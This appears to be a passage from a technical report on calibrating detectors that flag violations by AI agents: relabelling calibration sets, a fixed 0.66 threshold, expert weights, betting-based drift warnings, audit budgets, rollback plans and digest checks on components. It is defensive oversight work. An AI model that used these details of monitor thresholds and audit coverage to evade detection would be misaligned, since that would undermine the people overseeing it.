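| Statistic | What the company does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | Relabels and rescores it for the trial, then replaces it with the 180 new tasks | Reviewers reread a random sample of the labels that didn't change, and the detectors reproduce their logged scores |
| Running threshold | Resets it to 0.66 and holds it there | The threshold comes from the planned rank and number of tasks |
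| Expert weights | Replays them with the new labels | The new weights rank the trial's 40 violations above its harmless tasks at least as well as the old weights do |
| Per-agent profiles | Relabels violations and discounts old flag counts | Decisions about an agent don't depend on the exact discount |
| Betting process | Carries the wealth forward | Every calibration attempt, including discarded ones, has used its share of the budget |

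The threshold has to stay fixed because the certificate would not cover an adjusted one. If the company lets the threshold adjust to the traffic, it gives up the certificate and gets a limit on the long-run number of false alarms instead.

The company should also confirm that it is still running the same components it calibrated. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* describes a service in which each part can send a short digest of its model, documents and retrieval software, which the system compares with the digest on file before answering. In tests with unannounced changes, this comparison cut the share of later questions with a miss rate above the allowance from 29.8% to 0.4%. The company could run the same check on its detectors, prompts and agent models.

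With 180 tasks and a 0.25% chance of error, the allowance is 10.6%. The gambler now bets that the false-alarm rate is above 10.6%, using only tasks that the company picked for audit before seeing their scores. Audited tasks that turn out to be violations don't change the gambler's wealth. If the rate rose to 20%, a warning would typically take about 97 audited harmless tasks, which is more than a month at 80 audits a month. If it rose from 5% to 10%, the gambler's wealth would not be expected to grow, so the company would have to rely on the audit counts themselves. Using 1,000 harmless calibration tasks would lower the allowance to 7.1%.

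If a warning comes, the company may want to go back to the old weights and to stopping tasks at the first flag. It can prepare before the rollout by calibrating the old configuration on the 179 relabelled tasks, which uses another of its ten shares. Switching back then requires no new labels, as long as the agents' work still resembles those 179 tasks.
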